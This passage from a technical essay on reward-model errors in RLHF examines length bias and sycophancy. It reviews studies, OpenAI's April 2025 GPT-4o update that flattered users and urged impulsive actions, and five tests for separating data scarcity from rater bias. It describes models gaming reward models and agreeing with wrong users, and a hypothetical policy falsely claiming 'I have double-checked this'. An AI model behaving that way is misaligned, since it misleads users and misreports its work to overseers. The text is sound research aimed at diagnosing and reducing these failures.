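At much larger scale, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The effect of more data depended on the test:

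- On answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the point, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On coding, mathematics and knowledge questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder tests, and the smallest improved on none.
- On judgements of which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, more data brought no improvement at any size.

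The second result is the best evidence here that capacity limits reward models, since the small models still did poorly after training on millions of comparisons. But the tests came from outside StackExchange, so the small models may have learned to predict the votes reasonably well and failed to transfer what they learned.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the third result arose because the reward models and some of the test judges favoured different kinds of answers. The models initially gave length and formatting more weight than the votes reflected, but this excess shrank with more data and larger models. Some of the test judges, however, favoured long answers. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose the best of 256 answers, its results on Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, kept improving up to 10 million comparisons. Its results on Alpaca Eval, where scores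 rise strongly with length, peaked at 600,000.

A gold model can also have its own biases. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. They also had a different, much larger language model compare the best policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the option the gold judge rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

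## Length and sycophancy as test cases

Many models trained with RLHF exploit the reward model by giving longer answers and agreeing more readily with users who are wrong. Part of the length problem shrinks as datasets and reward models grow, because small reward models trained on little data learn length before most other things that raters care about. Sycophancy can increase even with unlimited comparisons if raters favour agreement, but there is less evidence about how much of it comes from raters.

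### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied reinforcement learning to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes to rank technical answers from StackExchange. RLCD replaced raters with a language model instructed to write a good and a bad answer to each prompt.

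Researchers measured the effect of length by sorting answers into groups, each covering a 20-token range of lengths (tokens are word fragments), and comparing the average reward within each group before and after training. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
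| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a KL coefficient three times as large, answers averaged only 120 tokens and the share not due to length rose to 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

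Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack, and 64% on RLCD. Answers from ordinary RLHF did about as well, at 58%, 58%, and 63%.

The annotators may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on the length formula (141 tokens against 118), yet the longest samples won only 48% of the time, while the trained model won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53%.

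### Why reward models favour long answers

A reward model can favour a long answer for three reasons:

- The answer is better because it contains more information. The true reward also favours it, so this isn't an error.
- Raters like length for its own sake, which is rater bias.
- The reward model relies on length more than the raters do. This can come from too few comparisons, unidentified scores or a limited model class.

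The longer answer won 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, which reflects a mixture of quality and taste. Separating the two requires pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for producing such pairs with a language model. One instruction makes an answer broad and vague, and another makes the vague version more concrete at roughly the same length. Comparing these two versions tests for a preference for vagueness while holding length nearly constant.

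The high correlations between length and reward can arise either because reward models exaggerate the raters' preference for length or because they weight length correctly but fail to learn much else. Suppose the rater reward is 0.3ℓ + g, where ℓ is length, g is everything else raters care about, and the two are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The longer answer then wins about 56% of comparisons, much as in WebGPT, but the correlation between length and the rater reward is only 0.29.

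Now suppose a reward model trained on too few comparisons learns 0.3ℓ + 0.3g, because length is easier to detect than g. Its weight on length is correct, but its scores correlate with length at 0.71. Under the exponential tilt, length accounts for half of the reward gain, compared with 8% under the rater reward. More comparisons would reduce length's share by improving the model's estimate of g.

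Singhal and colleagues' analysis of reward model training fits this explanation. The models made confident predictions on few training examples, and these predictions mostly favored the longer response, including when that was the wrong choice.

They also removed the preference for length from the data by discarding comparisons until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. An overall preference for longer answers in the labels can't explain RLCD's remaining correlation. Either the reward model gave length extra weight, or it rewarded some other trait that is more common in longer answers.

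Balancing lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons in all three cases, for instance from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT. It also shrank the datasets, so part of that drop may be due to having less data. But on Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time.

Adding comparisons worked more consistently. Singhal and colleagues paired a rejected answer to one prompt with a preferred answer to a different prompt, and labelled the rejected answer as better because it at least addressed the prompt. This lowered the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. No rater judged these pairs, so part of the original correlation came from the limited range of the comparisons. The new pairs may also have slightly favoured short answers, since rejected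 answers tended to be shorter.

The three correlations fall as the datasets get larger, from 0.72 with 19,600 comparisons to 0.55 with 100,000, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to be good evidence. Wang and colleagues provide a better test, because they used up to 150 times as many StackExchange comparisons as Stack contained. Their reward models' excess weight on length shrank with more data and larger models.

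More data from the same voters wouldn't remove their preference for length. An ensemble wouldn't help either if every member had learned that preference, as may have happened when Eisenstein and colleagues got longer summaries.

### Early evidence on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, which disagree about where it originates. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the sycophantic behaviours Perez and colleagues measured tended to increase with model size. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in pretrained PaLM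 models with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when a writer known as nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's pretrained models, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

These results concern the size of the language model being tested, not the size of its reward model or preference dataset. They show that more capable models aren't necessarily less sycophantic, but not whether a reward model trained on more comparisons would favour agreement less.

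In comparison data, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This is evidence of rater bias if designers want agreement to have no effect on ratings. Sharma and colleagues also traced sycophancy to reward models that favoured answers that agreed with the user. In their tests and similar ones by others, chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of questions when the user objected, depending on the model and the wording.

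### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how optimization changes the frequency of any behaviour. For a prompt that implies a false belief, let g be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if the answer corrects it. Let w = e^(r/β) be the weight that the exponential tilt gives an answer with reward r. Then

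change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, w) / (average of w),

where Cov is the covariance, and both it and the average are taken over the reference policy's answers.

The tilt multiplies each answer's probability by w and divides by the average of w, so the new rate of agreement is the average of g·w divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old rate, the average of g, gives the formula.

If the reference policy agrees with probability p, the change can also be written as

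p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / (average of w),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose agreeing answers all score 0.405 above correcting ones, as they would if raters chose them 60% of the time. With β = 0.2, optimization multiplies the odds of agreeing rather than correcting by 7.6. If the reference policy agrees 10% of the time, the optimized policy agrees 46% of the time, but if the reference policy agrees only 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to 0.8%. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs therefore becomes only slightly more sycophantic when trained on a biased reward, unless optimization is much stronger.

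When optimization is weak, w is approximately 1 + r/β, and whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the effect. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreeing answers all score 1, while a few correcting answers score much higher and the rest score 0. If 10% of the correcting answers score 3 and the reference policy agrees half of the time, the rate of agreement rises to 55% at β = 2 but falls to 48% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 0.5.

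A similar result holds for best-of-N selection. If u is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the rate of agreement changes by N · Cov(g, u^(N−1)). Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

### Why unlimited comparisons don't remove the bias

Optimization can only amplify a preference for agreement that the reward already contains. To trace that preference to raters, Shapira and colleagues assume that the raters' choice probabilities are known exactly and that the reward function can take any form. These assumptions eliminate estimation error and model-class error, so the learned reward equals the rater reward.

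They define a mixed pair as one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, each drawn from the reference policy. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

B = average of log(P(agreeing answer chosen) / P(correcting answer chosen)).

If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their rewards. Averaged over mixed pairs, B is therefore the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When B is positive, weak optimization increases sycophancy. This argument doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so the effect can occur without a shortage of data.

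B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, perhaps because they are absurd, lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. B is less useful for predicting the effect of stronger optimization. In this example, agreement falls only if β is above about 10. At lower values, the tilt favours the typical agreeing answers and nearly eliminates the absurd ones, so agreement rises.

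If no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, B and the reward gap can differ. Shapira and colleagues prove that

reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities for mixed pairs, and all real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B = 0.405 and δ = 0.2, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if ε is below about 6.5 percentage points. They also construct a four-answer example in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

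Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because agreeing answers can feel more supportive, or because a rater may share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture that having other people judge the answers would produce less sycophantic reward models, but they don't test this.

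They also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents optimization from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreeing answers all score 0.405 higher, λ is 0.405 for every β. This penalty doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, which is what the confidence-bound penalty lacked. But using it requires knowing which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them, and it only keeps sycophancy at the reference policy's level. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction experimentally, and they warn that optimization could exploit mistakes in whatever system detects agreement.

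### Reward models that score agreement higher

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or objects to the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

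The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models. It was slightly higher when the user objected to a previous answer than when the user suggested an answer.

Shapira and colleagues measured the scores of reward models trained on finite datasets, not B, so these figures don't show that raters prefer agreement on 30% to 40% of such prompts. A reward model whose scores depended on neither truth nor agreement would favour the agreeing answers on about half of the prompts by chance. The tested models favoured correction more often than not, and some of their preferences for agreement might come from failing to identify the correct answer.

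Style could also explain the result, since the two sets of instructions could have produced answers that differed in confidence or warmth. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't control for length, so a preference for long answers could look like a preference for agreement or hide one. Their prompts also include "What is your favorite color?", where a user who suggests blue isn't making a factual mistake.

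They then tested whether the score gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by which kind of answer the reward model favoured, sampled new answers from a different language model and applied best-of-N selection. Agreement increased with N on prompts where the reward model had favoured it and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the best-of-N test confirms the link from reward to behaviour but not the earlier link from raters to reward.

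Shapira and colleagues list further limitations. In practice, reward models learn from finite comparisons and training only approximates the exponential tilt, so the predicted effects could change. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models than the public ones tested in the study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce this behaviour and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

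OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

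The tests before release didn't prevent the problem. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the user results were positive.

This is what one would expect if the error came from raters. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the evidence that the model was ready, so a preference for agreement would have inflated both. A larger user test measuring the same approval might only have made OpenAI more confident. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts, which is the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy.

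A shortage of ratings seems a less likely cause, since 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But OpenAI doesn't report how many ratings it used or any results from training without them. It also calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this incident how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

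Yao and colleagues question how much sycophancy comes from preference training. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These included pretrained models, versions taken after supervised fine-tuning on example answers or after direct preference optimization, and final releases. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B".

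A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives its own answer and the probability it gives the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. For example, if a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, its lead is log 8, or 2.08. If the suggestion changes these to 60% and 30%, the lead falls to 0.69, so the push is 1.39 and the model keeps its answer. The same push would have made a model with a starting lead of 1 switch answers.

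Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20, so the later models often switched answers less, even though suggestions pushed them at least as hard. Counting only changed answers would make them look more resistant than they were.

Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues tested five pairs of pretrained and released models on four datasets, making ten comparisons per pair on each dataset of which of two suggestions swayed the model more. The released model matched its pretrained version in 196 of the 200 comparisons. Much of the effect came from simply mentioning an option, which swayed models at least half as much as a professor's endorsement.

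The results were different when the user objected to a correct answer. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named another option in the second turn, the models trained beyond pretraining switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion appeared before the question.

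This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Direct preference optimization reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family it increased at every stage. Raters' comparisons therefore can't be its only source, although they may have contributed indirectly. For example, OpenAI says it fine-tunes on answers written by people or by existing models, and an existing model could pass on behaviour it learned from raters.

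The results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which describes how preference optimization changes a policy that already agrees some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning that makes a model give in more often can increase p(1 − p), so that a biased reward then amplifies sycophancy more. Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if the reward favours correction, which might have happened in Tülu 3. But we can't use the theorem to work out how much of a released model's sycophancy comes from preference training, and if we compared released models with pretrained ones, we would attribute the effects of supervised fine-tuning to preference training.

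Yao and colleagues read only the first token of each answer and tested conversations of only two turns. Open-ended answers and models that reason before answering could behave differently. On one of the datasets, Yao and colleagues tested some larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The larger pretrained models were little firmer than the smaller ones, and suggestions still swayed models of every size.

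### What more data would change

The evidence about scale is stronger for length than for sycophancy:

| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that raters favour it | The longer answer won 56% of WebGPT comparisons, partly because of quality | Raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness |
| Larger reward models | Wang and colleagues found less excess weight on length | Shapira and colleagues found similar results from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters |
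| More comparisons | Wang and colleagues found less excess weight on length | Shapira and colleagues proved that the effect can survive unlimited comparisons, but did not vary their number |
| Sources besides comparisons | Reward models detect length easily | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning |

Even for length, the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much reinforcement learning lengthened answers, and paid raters may have different tastes from StackExchange voters. Singhal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, but used each of their original datasets at only one size.

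In their work on sycophancy, neither Shapira and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model. Shapira and colleagues compared three reward models, but these had different architectures, so their similar results don't isolate the effect of size. Wang and colleagues found steady improvement in detecting planted errors, which suggests that more comparisons could help reward models recognize when a user is wrong. But the errors in those tests were in the answers, not in the user's beliefs.

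On prompts where a reward model favours agreement, the effect of more data therefore depends on which answer raters prefer. If they prefer the correction and the model has failed to learn this, more comparisons should lead it to score the correction higher. If they prefer the agreeing answer, more comparisons would only reinforce the model's existing ranking.

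## How to tell data scarcity from rater bias

Suppose a newly trained policy starts ending its answers with "I have double-checked this" without checking anything, and the reward model scores such answers highly. More comparisons might correct this, or they might only measure the raters' trust in the sentence more precisely. The scores alone can't show which, because no calculation on them reveals an error that all reward models share. Five tests use other evidence to investigate the exploit's reward advantage, which is the average score of a fixed set of answers with the sentence minus their average score without it.

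### Test 1: refit on more comparisons

The developers train reward models on random subsets of their data and measure the advantage on the same answers each time. Take these invented results:

| Comparisons, n | Reward advantage | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | – |
| 20,000 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 40,000 | 0.525 | 0.125 |
| 80,000 | 0.4625 | 0.0625 |

Each doubling of the data lowers the advantage by half as much as the previous one, so the remaining falls add up to 0.0625 and the advantage approaches 0.40. The formula 0.40 + 0.50 · (10,000/n) fits all four values exactly. At 80,000 comparisons, 0.0625 of the advantage is estimation error and 0.40 is systematic error, assuming the sentence makes an answer neither better nor worse. If the sentence misleads users and lowers quality by 0.2, the systematic error is 0.60.

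If the advantage shrinks towards its true value, more comparisons are needed. If it levels off too high, more comparisons of the same kind won't be enough, but the raters aren't necessarily at fault. When the sentence never appears in the comparisons, its score depends on the network's inductive bias. The advantage could then stay at 0.90 however many similar comparisons are added, even if every rater would object to the sentence.

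The extrapolation is also sensitive to small measurement errors. The curve 0.20 + 0.68 · √(10,000/n) comes within about 0.03 of all four values, and a power law that falls to zero comes within 0.05. With measurement errors of that size, the systematic part could be 0.40, 0.20 or zero. Averaging over several subsets of each size reduces these errors, except at 80,000, where there is only one dataset. Small subsets also need as many training updates as large ones, because otherwise the effect of shorter training will look like the effect of having less data.

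Noisy labels can produce what looks like an exploit. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of a public dataset. As the share rose from 0 to 50%, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. At 50% the labels contain no information, so rater preferences cannot explain the correlation. Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so it can be high even when they barely differ. The advantage of longer answers in reward units is a safer measure, because with purely random labels it should shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

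### Test 2: ask the original raters

The developers show raters from the original pool pairs of answers, one with the sentence and one without. They mix these pairs into the raters' ordinary work, keep the usual instructions, and don't say what they are looking for. If the raters reject the sentence, the reward model has failed to learn their preference. If they approve of it, their choices teach the reward model to favour it, which is rater bias unless the sentence really improves answers.

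The size of the majority matters too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' taste explains all of a 0.40 plateau if they choose the sentence 60% of the time. If they choose it 55% of the time, their taste explains only 0.20, and the other 0.20 comes from missing coverage or a narrow model class. It takes about 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% preference from an even split.

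When raters reject a sentence that raises the reward model's score, the developers can add the new comparisons to the training data and refit the model. If the sentence then no longer raises the score, including on other prompts, the original data lacked such comparisons. If it still raises the score even on pairs in the training set, the network may be unable to represent the raters' preference.

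Approval from these raters is weak evidence of quality. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Rejection can also mislead, because when two answers differ in only one sentence, raters notice a sentence they might have passed over in ordinary work. Some of the pairs should therefore differ in other ways as well.

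### Auditing the raters' state

The same people may also choose differently under different conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained exposure to distressing material leads raters to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone advice. In one illustration, 20% of labels come from raters in this state, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than usual. If the usual rate is 50%, the pooled rate is 53%. This adds 0.12 to the reward gap, and collecting more labels does not remove it.

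Raters who work under the same conditions may shift together, which makes the effect harder to detect. In the framework, 1,000 raters with a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. The standard error of a choice rate near 50% is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, so a study that collects one judgement from each of 1,000 raters could easily miss a shift of 3 points.

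Developers with timestamps and rater identities can check directly whether choices drift during a session, change after many sensitive prompts, or shift across raters at the same time. The hypothesis of a shift loses support if choices are stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions.

The framework also includes an audit for outsiders, who can see only a model's answers. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral information, and cases on the border between refusal and emotional support. Auditors sample at least five answers per prompt and measure, for example, how early an answer validates the user and how much it validates compared with how much it advises. The framework makes five predictions:

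- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The comforting pattern in answers is strongest on trauma and loneliness prompts and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to advice when a user is in distress.
- Affected models refuse less often in borderline cases.

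The framework has no results yet. Its planned pilot compares three training stages of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and would only check whether the measurements work. It couldn't show that the raters' state caused a comforting style, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training. Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires data that companies don't publish.

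### Test 3: bring in trusted judges

Next, the developers give the same pairs to experts, to raters with better information, or to an automatic verifier. For the double-checking sentence, the extra information could be a log of what the policy did. If the original raters approve of the supposed exploit and the trusted judges reject it, the cause is rater bias. If both approve, it may be a real improvement, or the judges may share the raters' weakness.

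Changing one thing at a time gives a clearer answer. Developers can test whether the original raters lacked information by showing them the log, and whether the problem is specific to that group by giving new raters the original task. If the log changes the original raters' choices, developers can keep those raters and change the task.

When the true reward is known, developers can compare a reward model trained on human labels with one trained on labels computed from the true reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) made this comparison for video games, using the game's score to compute the second set of labels. It attributes the difference between the two kinds of reward model to mislabelling and to people wanting something other than a high score. In Enduro, a racing game, both kinds matched the true reward well.

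Trusted judges also make errors, so using two is safer. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge model. A verifier may check only part of what makes an answer good. In an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on correctness alone made answers more accurate, but people generally found the explanations unconvincing. Raters who dislike an answer that passes a verifier are therefore not necessarily biased.

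### Test 4: enlarge the reward model

The developers train a larger reward model on the same comparisons. If the advantage falls a lot, the smaller model may have been too simple to express the raters' preferences. If the advantage barely changes, capacity probably isn't the problem.

A larger network may also cope better with noisy labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score margin of an 86-million-parameter model, while halving it for a 2-billion-parameter model took 33%. The two models also had different architectures, so size may not explain the difference. As with the earlier scaling experiments, developers need to repeat the test at several dataset sizes to separate the effect of greater capacity from that of faster learning. The training data should include exploit pairs, because otherwise the larger network may only extrapolate differently.

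A larger dataset does not correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes reward models trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when each query contained two answers, but scored GPT-3.5's higher when each query contained four.

The standard choice model assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on the other answers on offer. This can fail when some of the answers are similar. Suppose 60% of raters like thorough answers and 40% like short ones, and a query offers three similar thorough answers and one short one. Each thorough answer wins 20% of the time and the short one wins 40%, so the fitted reward for the short answer is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than for each thorough one. In a pairwise comparison, though, each thorough answer would beat the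 short one 60% of the time. Changing the query format or the choice model fixes this.

### Test 5: change only the suspected feature

Some features can be removed by deleting a sentence, but others, such as jargon or vagueness, require a rewrite. If the score changes when only the feature changes, the reward model responds to the feature itself; otherwise, the high-scoring answers must have something else in common. This test shows what changes the score but not why, so the original raters and trusted judges should compare the same matched pairs.

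*DynaCF* (2026) gives a way to measure the effect by rewriting the preferred answer to remove surface features. Let m be the margin before the rewrite, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and let m′ be the margin after it. The measures are |m − m′| and whether m′ is negative. If the two answers score 2.0 and 1.5 and the rewrite scores 1.2, the margin goes from 0.5 to −0.3, so the reward model had ranked the pair correctly only because of the surface features.

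Rewriting can change more than the developers intend. The procedure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore rewrites twice, first to exaggerate the feature and then to remove it, and compares the two rewritten versions, so that both carry traces of the rewriter's style.

Testing for sycophancy requires a different kind of pair, because sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the prompt. *SWAY* (2026) measures it in language models by changing only the user's expressed stance. Developers could adapt this to a reward model by scoring the same answer under two opposite stances.

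Developers who don't know which feature to suspect can search for one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates descriptions of what a reward model favours, then rewrites rejected answers to fit those descriptions, producing corrective training data. The features it describes include friendly, validating language and direct answers to the question. Designers usually want direct answers, so a reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't an error in itself.

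Akter and colleagues (2026, Findings of ACL) developed evaluator stress tests from a similar idea. As Afrin and Shihab describe them, the tests use controlled edits to separate sensitivity to exploitable features from improvements in content. For instance, changing the layout should not change the score, while an edit that makes the answer wrong should lower it. In reinforcement learning environments, the tests have a reported precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7%, so roughly a fifth of their alarms are false and they miss roughly a fifth of the cases.

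Those figures warrant caution. The first version of *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported the same precision and recall for six anomaly detectors. The detectors covered games, simulated robots and purpose-built environments, and three experts labelled the 2,156 episodes used to evaluate them. Two of the detectors compared the proxy reward with the true reward, which developers of language models can't observe.

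### New judgements of matched pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* nearly combines tests 2 and 5. It covers length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, it collected three new human judgements on each of 100 matched pairs. It then compared the majority judgement with the preferences of four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public set of comparisons.

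The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for list structure. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did.

In the training data, when only one of two answers had list structure, the original annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The original annotators, the new judges and the reward models therefore largely agree in favoring lists, so collecting more comparisons would probably preserve that preference. Whether the preference is an error depends on what the designers want.

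The original annotators had also chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, but the new judges liked jargon much less than the reward models did. In ordinary pairs, jargon may accompany real expertise, and a reward model can't separate the two without matched pairs. But the new judges may also have had different tastes from the original annotators. A strict version of test 2 would require going back to those annotators, which the study did not do. Its training collection merges several older datasets.

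The 39.4% figure also overstates how often the reward models were wrong. Suppose each judge prefers the plainer version 60% of the time. A majority of three then prefers it on only 65% of pairs, so a reward model that always favoured the plainer version would still disagree with the majority on 35% of them. A more informative measure is the difference between how often people and reward models chose the exaggerated version overall, which averaged 20.5 percentage points.

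The study then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs that labelled the exaggerated version as worse. This halved the average difference to 10.0 points, lowered the disagreement rate to 32.5%, and barely changed scores on a general benchmark. The new labels came from a rule rather than from human raters, so the method can correct rater bias as well as missing data if the rule is right.

### Choosing a remedy

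With matched pairs confirming that the reward model responds to the suspected feature, the other four tests point to different remedies:

| Refits on more data | Original raters | Trusted judges | Larger reward model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage keeps shrinking towards its true value | Reject | Reject | May also help | More comparisons |
| Advantage levels off | Reject | Reject | No consistent improvement | Comparisons on new responses |
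| Advantage levels off, even with exploit pairs in the data | Reject | Reject | Advantage falls and stays lower as n grows | A larger model |
| Advantage levels off | Approve, but reject when better informed | Reject | Little change | Changed instructions or raters |
| Advantage levels off | Approve even when better informed | Reject | Little change | Different raters or an explicit correction of the reward |

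Real exploits can have several causes. In the earlier example, if raters choose the sentence 55% of the time while trusted judges consider it neutral, about 0.06 of the 0.4625 advantage is sampling error, 0.20 comes from coverage or the model class, and 0.20 comes from the raters. Unlimited comparisons of the old kind would remove only the 0.06. Comparisons that include the sentence, with a larger model if necessary, could remove another 0.20. Removing the remaining 0.20 would require better judgements or a correction.

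Errors can also cancel. If raters slightly disliked a harmless sentence and the network's inductive bias favoured it by the same amount, the advantage would be zero. A larger reward model that learned the raters' preference would then increase the total error. Developers should therefore remeasure the advantage after each change.

An explicit correction, such as the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, subtracts the estimated error from the score of every answer with the feature. This can also remove something useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues (2025) for two methods that reduced the correlation between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization towards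 others, so the developers may soon have a new exploit to test.

### The cost of trustworthy labels

In 2023, *AlpacaFarm* paid crowdworkers $0.25 per comparison, based on a target of $15 an hour and about a minute per pair. At that price, increasing the dataset from 80,000 to 160,000 comparisons would cost $20,000 and lower the advantage in the example only from 0.4625 to 0.431. Asking the original raters for 200 judgements would cost $50.

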